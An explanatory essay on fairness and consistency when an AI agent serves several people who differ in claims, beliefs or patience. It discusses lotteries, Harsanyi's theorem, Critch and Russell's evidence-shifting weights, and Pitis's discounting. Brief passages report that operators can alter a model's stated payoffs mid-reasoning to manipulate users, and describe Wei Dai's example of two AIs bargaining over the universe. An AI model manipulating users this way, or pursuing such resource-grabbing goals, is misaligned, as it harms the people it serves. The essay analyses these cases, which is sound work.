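Employers and hospitals increasingly use machine learning to score people and then select those with the highest scores. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that many of these systems should use a weighted lottery instead. Drawing on Broome's idea that a weaker claim is still a claim, they require that every claim bring some chance and that a stronger claim bring a better one. One way to satisfy both requirements is to draw people one at a time, giving each remaining person a chance in proportion to their claim. If three people with claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 compete for one place, their chances are 45%, 30% and 25%.

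Their second argument is that the scores are uncertain. In a census dataset that researchers often use to test income predictions, 95% of people have recorded features that match examples in both the high-income and low-income groups. Models with similar overall accuracy can also disagree about the same person. Always selecting the top scorer treats small and perhaps accidental differences as decisive.

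The third argument concerns repeated rejection. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of hiring software. Suppose ten employers each interview the top 20% of the same applicants, using the same scores. Then 80% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If each employer instead held its own lottery, giving every applicant a 20% chance of an interview, only about 11% would get no interview.

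Jain and colleagues describe opposing work that regards arbitrary differences between models as unfair in themselves. It proposes to reduce them by changing how the models are trained or by making no prediction in doubtful cases. Some philosophers reject Broome's framework because they see no way to compare the strength of claims. Jain and colleagues reply that any formula for allocating scarce goods has to make such doubtful comparisons.

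A more direct objection is that uncertainty does not by itself favour a lottery. If the best available estimates are a benefit of 0.9 for Ann and 0.6 for Bob, choosing Ann has an expected benefit of 0.9. A lottery that gives her a 60% chance and Bob 40% has an expected benefit of 0.78, however uncertain the estimates are. Uncertainty reduces the expected benefit lost by holding a lottery where it brings the estimates closer together. If they are 0.76 and 0.74, a coin toss lowers the expected benefit by only 0.01. So the argument from uncertainty is good when the estimates are close, but when they are further apart the case for a lottery has to rest on Broome's view of claims, which Harsanyi would reject.

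The argument from repeated rejection does not depend on that view, because it is about results. But it does not support lotteries in particular. If ten employers can each interview 20% of applicants, they could coordinate to interview everybody twice. Independent lotteries are a second-best solution for employers who share no records, just as a fresh coin flip is for an AI without memory. If the shared supplier ran a single draw for all ten employers, 80% of applicants would again get no interview.

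### Draws that bind

A lottery run by a computer program is easy to repeat. A user who loses can open a new session and ask again, like the child in Machina's example who loses the mother's coin toss and wants another, and an assistant that has no record of the first draw has no reason to refuse. An operator could also rerun the program until it selects a favourite, or assign numbers to people after seeing the result. To give people a real chance, the operator has to fix the rule and the list of claimants before the draw, use a source of randomness that nobody involved can predict or control, and keep a record that the losers can check.

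Operators can also change an AI's priorities after training. Zhu and colleagues interrupt their model after it has written down the payoffs for the user and itself, alter the numbers to reflect a different pricing plan, and let it continue, which changes its answers without retraining. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could use this to manipulate users. An audit that checked only the training reward would miss such a change.

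The computer engineer Wei Dai described a case in which the parties to a lottery are AIs. One wants paperclips and the other staples. Each has utility 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its chosen item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both would fail if, for instance, they fought a ruinous war or divided the universe equally. They could avoid this by merging into a single AI that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities.

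Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI would each have a 30% chance of success in a war, while a merged AI could reach the paperclip target with probability 0.9 or the staple target with probability 0.95. If the merged AI weighted the two goals equally, it would always make staples, so the paperclip AI would have no chance and would refuse to merge. A fair coin toss between the goals would give the AIs chances of 45% and 47.5%, which both prefer to war. But no agent that maximises expected utility can strictly prefer a toss between two goals to pursuing the better one. Setting the weights so that the goals tie would permit a toss, but the slightest news about either probability would break the tie. Wei Dai concluded that two rational AIs may agree to merge only into one that is "irrational" by the standard theory, so we should not expect that theory to constrain them.

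One reply is that the AIs should toss a coin they both trust, and only then build a successor with the winner's utility function. The successor satisfies every axiom of expected utility. The pair's joint preference still violates independence, since they prefer the toss to either successor, but after the toss nobody is left to act on that preference. The loser's goal no longer has any influence, so there is also no temptation to reverse the plan. This method works if both AIs can check the coin and the successor's design, and if they are dividing everything only once. An assistant that will serve both Ann and Bob again tomorrow cannot drop the loser's utilities from its calculations, so it needs another way to stick to the result of today's draw.

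## People who differ in beliefs or patience

A planner who maximises a fixed weighted sum of people's utilities can replan at any time without wanting to reverse an earlier plan, as long as everyone uses the same probabilities and discounts the future at the same rate. This consistency has so far been one clear advantage of adding up utilities over the fairer rules, but people who share an AI system may well differ in both their probabilities and their discount rates.

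### Harsanyi's theorem with subjective probabilities

Savage showed in 1954 that if a person's preferences among uncertain prospects satisfy seven axioms, those preferences reveal subjective probabilities as well as a utility function. The probabilities can differ from person to person, and when they do, Harsanyi's theorem becomes an impossibility result. Suppose that Ann, Bob and society all satisfy Savage's axioms, that society follows ex ante Pareto, and that Ann and Bob rank at least one pair of prospects the same way. Mongin proved in 1995 that if Ann and Bob have different utility functions, they must have identical probabilities.

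The proof, which Mongin and Pivato sketch, begins as Harsanyi's does. Society's value for a prospect must be a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities, but each of them now uses their own probabilities. In state s, the sum contains the terms

a₁ × p₁(s) × u₁ + a₂ × p₂(s) × u₂,

where 1 stands for Ann and 2 for Bob. Ann's utility therefore counts for a₁p₁(s) in that state and Bob's for a₂p₂(s). Savage's axioms require society to value outcomes in the same way in every state, so the ratio of these two numbers cannot change from state to state. This means that p₁(s)/p₂(s) is constant, and because each person's probabilities add up to 1, the constant must be 1.

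If Ann thinks the probability of rain is 0.9 and Bob thinks it is 0.1, an equally weighted sum of their expected utilities counts Ann's utility nine times as much as Bob's when it rains and a ninth as much when it stays dry, so no single social utility function can have both sets of weights.

Weakening the axioms of rationality does little to avoid the impossibility. Mongin and Pivato report that it remains if statewise dominance replaces Savage's version of independence. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to much more general preferences, and finds that a planner who follows the Pareto principle must ignore somebody unless there is a probability distribution that everyone considers most plausible. One could let society value the same outcome differently in different states, but its preferences would then no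 longer reveal a unique set of probabilities.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

The other possibility is to weaken ex ante Pareto. Suppose that under a project Ann gains 20 and Bob loses 10 in one state, while Bob gains 20 and Ann loses 10 in the other. Each thinks the state in which they gain has a probability of 0.6. Both therefore expect 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 and support the project, but only because they disagree about which state is more likely. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity".

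A utilitarian might accept this project anyway, since the total is 10 in either state. But if the loss is 25, Ann and Bob each still expect a gain, of 2, while the total is −5 in either state. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political example. Supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side, so both groups welcome a rule that requires a two-thirds majority.

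Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that society should follow unanimous preferences only when people agree on the probabilities of all the events that matter to the choice. Under this restriction, society's utility for outcomes is a weighted sum of people's utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Society need not follow Ann and Bob's shared preference about the project above, because they disagree about the probabilities of its two results.

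Mongin and Pivato show that people can agree on the probabilities and still all be mistaken. Ann and Bob both start with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 for three states. Ann then learns privately that the third state is false, and Bob learns privately that the first is false. One option gives each of them 100 in the first and third states, and the other does so in the second. Each now believes the first option has a 0.96 probability of giving them 100, so even the restricted principle requires society to choose it. But anyone who combined their information would know that the second state is true. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) uses the name "complementary ignorance" for such cases.

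When we average people's probabilities, the result can also depend on whether we do so before or after learning something new. Suppose Ann gives clouds a probability of 0.9, and rain a probability of 0.8 if there are clouds. Bob's figures are 0.1 and 0.2. If clouds appear and we average their updated forecasts, the probability of rain is 0.5. If we average their original probabilities and then update, it is 0.74, because Ann's better prediction of the clouds gives her forecast nine times the weight of Bob's. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) shows that if the two procedures must always agree, and society must also respect certain unanimous judgements, one person's beliefs decide everything.

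Others have restricted the Pareto principle differently. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people whose beliefs are sets of probability distributions. It finds that spurious unanimity can arise even when everyone has the same set, and applies the principle only where people share tastes. Pivato, in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, applies it only to preferences that stay stable in the long run as people learn, and shows that this still makes the planner a utilitarian.

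### Weights that follow the evidence

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) keep ex ante Pareto in full and ask what it requires of an agent that acts for people with different beliefs. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between two people, here called Ann and Bob. Each has utility 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Ann is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

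| Policy | Ann expects | Bob expects | Total if red | Total if green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| All to Ann if red, all to Bob if green | 27 | 27 | 30 | 30 |

Before they see the cake, both prefer the policy that amounts to a bet on its colour. A robot that adds up their expected utilities with equal weights also prefers the bet, which totals 54, to splitting the cake, which totals 40. But if the robot adds up their utilities again after seeing a red cake, the bet totals only 30, so it splits the cake. It has reversed its own plan, as also happens under the ex ante Nash rule after a coin toss. Other fixed weights don't help, because the robot splits the cake whatever its colour if Ann's weight is between one-third and two-thirds of the total, and favours the same person every time if her weight is outside that range.

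To find out which weights do work, suppose that the robot can also choose at random between policies. The pairs of expected utilities it can offer then form a convex set. For any Pareto-optimal policy, there are therefore weights w₁ and w₂ such that the policy maximises

w₁E₁[u₁] + w₂E₂[u₂],

where E₁ is an expectation according to Ann's beliefs and E₂ according to Bob's. Each expectation is an average over what the robot might observe, so we can write the sum as

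Σₒ (w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[u₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[u₂ | o]).

The robot's actions after observing o affect only the term for o, so the best policy must then maximise that term. Ann's weight in it is w₁P₁(o) and Bob's is w₂P₂(o), so the robot multiplies each person's original weight by the probability that person gave to o. It also uses each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action will serve them. After each further observation, it multiplies each person's weight again by the probability that person gave to that observation, given what the robot had already seen and done.

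For example, Ann and Bob start with weights of ½ each. Ann puts the probability of rain at 0.9 and Bob puts it at 0.1. If it rains, the weights become 0.45 and 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1 in Ann's favour. If it stays dry, the ratio is 9 to 1 in Bob's favour. If it rains again on the second day and neither has changed their forecast, Ann's advantage grows to 81 to 1. If only Bob has learned from the first day and raised his forecast to 0.5, her advantage is about 16 to 1.

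In the cake example, the robot gives someone the whole cake if their weight is more than twice the other person's. The ratio is 9 to 1, so one person gets it all. If Ann and Bob had been only 60% sure of their colours, the ratio would have been 1.5 to 1 and the robot would have split the cake. They would have wanted that too, since the bet would have been worth only 18 to each. If people have the same beliefs, everyone's weight changes by the same factor and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

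An agent with these shifting weights is dynamically consistent, because by following them it does what the original plan required. But it violates separability, since it has to remember how well each person predicted past events.

### Is the bet fair to the loser?

If the cake is red, Bob gets none. Critch and Russell compare the policy with a bet between two friends who disagree about the year Michael Jackson was born. Whoever holds the money should give it to the winner. Bob accepted the terms because he expected to gain, and if the robot split the cake after all, it would take from Ann something she had won at the risk of getting nothing.

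This defence resembles the case for obeying a fair coin, but Ann and Bob disagree about the odds. When a hospital tosses a coin for a kidney, each patient has a 50% chance and both know it. Here, Ann and Bob each think they have a 90% chance of the cake, and they can't both be right. If Ann's forecast is accurate, Bob had only a 10% chance.

The bet also looks bad to anyone who adds up utilities with a single set of probabilities. As the table shows, it gives a total of 30 whatever colour the cake is, while splitting the cake would give 40. A robot that follows the bet therefore violates statewise dominance, judged by its own equally weighted sum. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument from full information applies here too, because we know in advance that we would prefer to split the cake once we had seen it.

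With a single cake, the loss is limited. If a shared AI applies the rule to everything it does, small disagreements can be enough to make someone lose influence over all its later decisions. Suppose it rains on 60% of days, and Ann always forecasts a 60% chance of rain while Bob always forecasts 50%. After a typical year, Ann's weight is more than 1,500 times Bob's, although the weather may have nothing to do with what either wants from the AI. Even if Bob starts by treating every long-run frequency of rain as equally likely and learns from each day, Ann's advantage after the same year is about 16 to 1.

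Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, offers another reading of the formula, in which the weights change exactly as probabilities would if the agent were comparing two hypotheses. One is that Ann is right about the world and her utility function is the correct one to pursue. The other is that both are true of Bob. Critch concedes that this mixes "is" and "ought", which many would regard as a mistake. This reading does not justify the bet, because predicting the weather well doesn't give anyone a stronger claim to cake.

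Critch also lists practical limits of the theorem. It does not determine the original weights or guarantee that people do better than they would without an agreement, since a policy that ignores Bob entirely can be Pareto optimal. It also assumes that Ann and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Ann hasn't, she might do better to offer him some of her weight in exchange for that evidence.

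People may also lie about their beliefs. Suppose Bob privately agrees with Ann that the cake has a 90% chance of being red. If he says so, the robot splits it and he gets 20. Suppose he claims instead that the chances are even. If the cake is red, the robot weights Ann and Bob 0.9 to 0.5 and still splits it. If the cake is green, the weights are 0.1 to 0.5 and Bob gets the whole cake. By his real beliefs, he now expects 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21, and Ann expects 18.

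In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Silviu Pitis raises an objection that applies to agents that know more than their principals. If the robot has good evidence that the cake is red, it can see that the bet will give Ann 30 and Bob nothing. It would then be like Teresa when she knows which child the unequal medicine will favour and the guardians do not. Pitis concludes that we should try to unify the probabilities. One way is to work out what each person would prefer if they held the agent's probabilities.

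That restores Harsanyi's theorem, but it means overruling a policy that both principals favour. They may have good reason to distrust the agent's forecasts, and if so, they may decide not to share an agent. Critch and Russell want to prevent this because they fear that nations unable to agree on a joint AI system will race to build rival ones. The agent could partly address the problem by telling Ann and Bob what it knows before they settle its policy. If the evidence convinces them, they will no longer want to bet. If it doesn't, a bet with a fixed and explicit stake seems easier to defend than a formula that can gradually remove somebody's influence over everything.

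### Work, play and different discount factors

Differences in patience cause a similar problem even when everyone agrees about the facts. A person with a discount factor of γ counts a reward t steps in the future at γᵗ times its value. Pitis imagines an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so future play matters little. A day of work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. These could be one person's conflicting aims or the interests of two principals. Adding them up gives:

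| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It replans every day and so plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table. Foresight does not help, because today's choice does not affect what the agent can do later, and a day of play is worth more today than a day of work.

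Suppose that each person's preferences obey expected utility and are dynamically consistent, that people can have any discount factors, and that everyone has some influence on the combined ranking. Pitis proves that no combined ranking that depends only on the present state can then satisfy all of expected utility, Pareto indifference and dynamic consistency.

The main step is to compare how much a change in tomorrow's prospects counts today and tomorrow. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum with weights w₁ and w₂. If a change raises the values of tomorrow's prospects by d₁ for one person and d₂ for the other, its value today is

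w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂.

Tomorrow, its value is w₁d₁ + w₂d₂. If the discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ differ, we can choose d₁ and d₂ so that today's and tomorrow's sums have opposite signs, and the agent changes its mind overnight.

The agent can avoid the problem by multiplying each person's weight by that person's discount factor after each step. In the example, the weights on play and work start at 1 each and become 0.5 and 0.9 on the second day. Working every day is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more before starting work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68. The agent therefore starts work as planned.

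Pitis calls the resulting rewards non-Markovian, because the reward for an action depends on the past as well as on the present state. The agent only needs to store one extra number for each person, rather than its whole history.

Economists have found the same conflict. According to *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), if people differ at all in patience, every Pareto-efficient way of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent unless one person decides everything. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) cites work that avoids the conflict by weakening the Pareto principle. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) describes other economists' work that lets the weights change over time and finds a specific rule the weights must follow to restore consistency. The impossibility therefore depends on using the same weights whenever the group reconsiders its decision.

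People who decide for others do seem to take such a fresh look. In the experiments of *Present bias and collective dynamic choice in the lab*, subjects acted as social planners for people who differed in patience. Three-quarters of the planners were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

### The hotel that never expands

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study how an agent can compute the best plan in such cases. In their main example, two people, here Ann and Bob, own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. In any year, they can expand it. They then each lose $1 million that year and earn $6 million in every later year. Ann's discount factor is ⅔ and Bob's is ⅓. In millions of dollars, the discounted values are:

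| Years before expanding | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Ann would expand at once and Bob never would. The total is highest if they wait for two years. If they postpone the expansion by one year, Ann loses 0.67 and Bob gains 1.67, valued at the time, so Bob's gain is 2.5 times Ann's loss. Seen from the start, however, Bob's gain shrinks to a third with each year that passes and Ann's loss only to two-thirds, so the ratio halves every year. It is 2.5 in the first year, 1.25 in the second and 0.625 in the third, so postponing raises the total in the first two years but lowers it in the third.

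Now suppose the two years have passed and the agent plans again with equal weights. The hotel is as it was at the start, so the table still applies, and the agent again decides to wait two years. If it keeps replanning, it never expands the hotel, and the total is 13.50 instead of 14.11. Ann gets her worst result and Bob his best. Even an agent that foresees this will not expand, because whenever it plans with equal weights, expanding immediately is worse than any other plan in the table, including never expanding.

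With Pitis's remedy, the weights after two years are 4/9 for Ann and 1/9 for Bob, a ratio of 4 to 1. Expanding at once then scores 4 × 11 + 2 = 46, compared with 45 for waiting another year and 40.5 for never expanding, so the agent carries out the original plan.

The agent has to know how many years have passed. A memoryless policy that expands with probability ¼ each year gives a total of 13.67, which is better than always expanding at once or never expanding, but less than 14.11. Bahmani and colleagues prove that the best plan never has to randomise or use anything beyond the current state and the number of steps so far.

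Their method first finds the long-term policy that is best for the most patient person, using the others' interests in order of patience to break ties. Eventually, departing from this policy to benefit someone less patient is no longer worthwhile, for the same reason that postponing the expansion stops being worthwhile. The method finds a step after which no departure is worthwhile and works backwards from there.

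As long as people's discount factors are not too close together, the calculation takes polynomial time, so it stays manageable as the problem grows. If they are close, one person's interests take a long time to outweigh another's. In one example, the agent has to plan 762 steps ahead with discount factors of 10/19 and 11/21, and about 120,000 steps ahead with 100/199 and 101/201.

Bahmani and colleagues prove that looking only for memoryless policies makes the problem harder. Deciding whether any memoryless policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, even with only two people who receive identical rewards, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case.

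### Who controls the later years

An agent that keeps to its plan in this way gives patient people more and more weight. In the work-or-play example, the weight on work is about 357 times the weight on play after ten days. Discount factors that are closer together have the same effect more slowly. If Ann's is 0.99 a year and Bob's is 0.95, Ann has about eight times Bob's weight after 50 years.

Bob has no objection at the start, because he cares less than Ann about what happens in 50 years. When the time comes, he cares about it as much as he once cared about the first year, but the agent now does mostly what Ann wants. Like the bet on the cake, the arrangement is efficient by everyone's original standards but leaves one of them with little influence later. Pitis calls the general problem a dictatorship of the first period. The problem is more serious if the people change, because a later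 generation would have to live by weights that an earlier one chose.

Pitis therefore proposes a compromise called historical discounting. After each step, the agent takes a weighted average of the shifted weights and the original ones, with a weight of η on the shifted ones. If η is 1, it keeps to the original plan forever, and if η is 0, it starts afresh every day. Pitis tests this on a version of the example in which the wish to play every day gradually gives way, over ten days, to a wish to play occasionally:

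| η | What the agent does | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every ten days | 3.105 |
| 0.5 | Plays for three days, then every ten days | 2.932 |
| 0 | Plays for five days, then every ten days | 2.635 |

With η at 0.9, the agent achieves 97% of the highest possible value by the first day's standards and still adapts to the new preferences, but it is no longer fully dynamically consistent. That seems reasonable when the people or their preferences have changed. Someone still has to choose η, though, and consistency doesn't determine how long an old plan should bind people.

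### What is left of the argument from consistency

When people differ in beliefs or patience, fixed weights no longer let a planner follow ex ante Pareto and take a fresh look at every choice without reversing earlier plans. A planner who wants to avoid reversals and give people whatever they all prefer must change the weights as time passes. Combining the two results, person i's weight after t steps is

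wᵢ × γᵢᵗ × Pᵢ(everything observed so far).

This formula depends on the past, so the planner has given up separability. Hammond's argument for expected utility relied on separability, and defenders of the coin toss replied that a planner may need to remember who had a chance. A utilitarian who uses these weights can hardly object to that reply just because it relies on memory. The choice of starting point also matters, as it does for a resolute prioritarian. If Ann and Bob had got their robot a day later, the previous day's rain would not have changed their weights.

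Utilitarians can keep separability by using the same probabilities and discount factor for everyone. For beliefs, there is an independent reason to do this, because a forecast can be wrong and a planner who acts on a false one may harm the person who made it. It is harder to say what would make Bob's impatience wrong. Pitis asks whether a planner could instead use an "objective" time preference, and leaves the question open. In either case, the planner may have to reject something that everyone affected prefers, and utilitarians object to ex post egalitarianism for the same reason.
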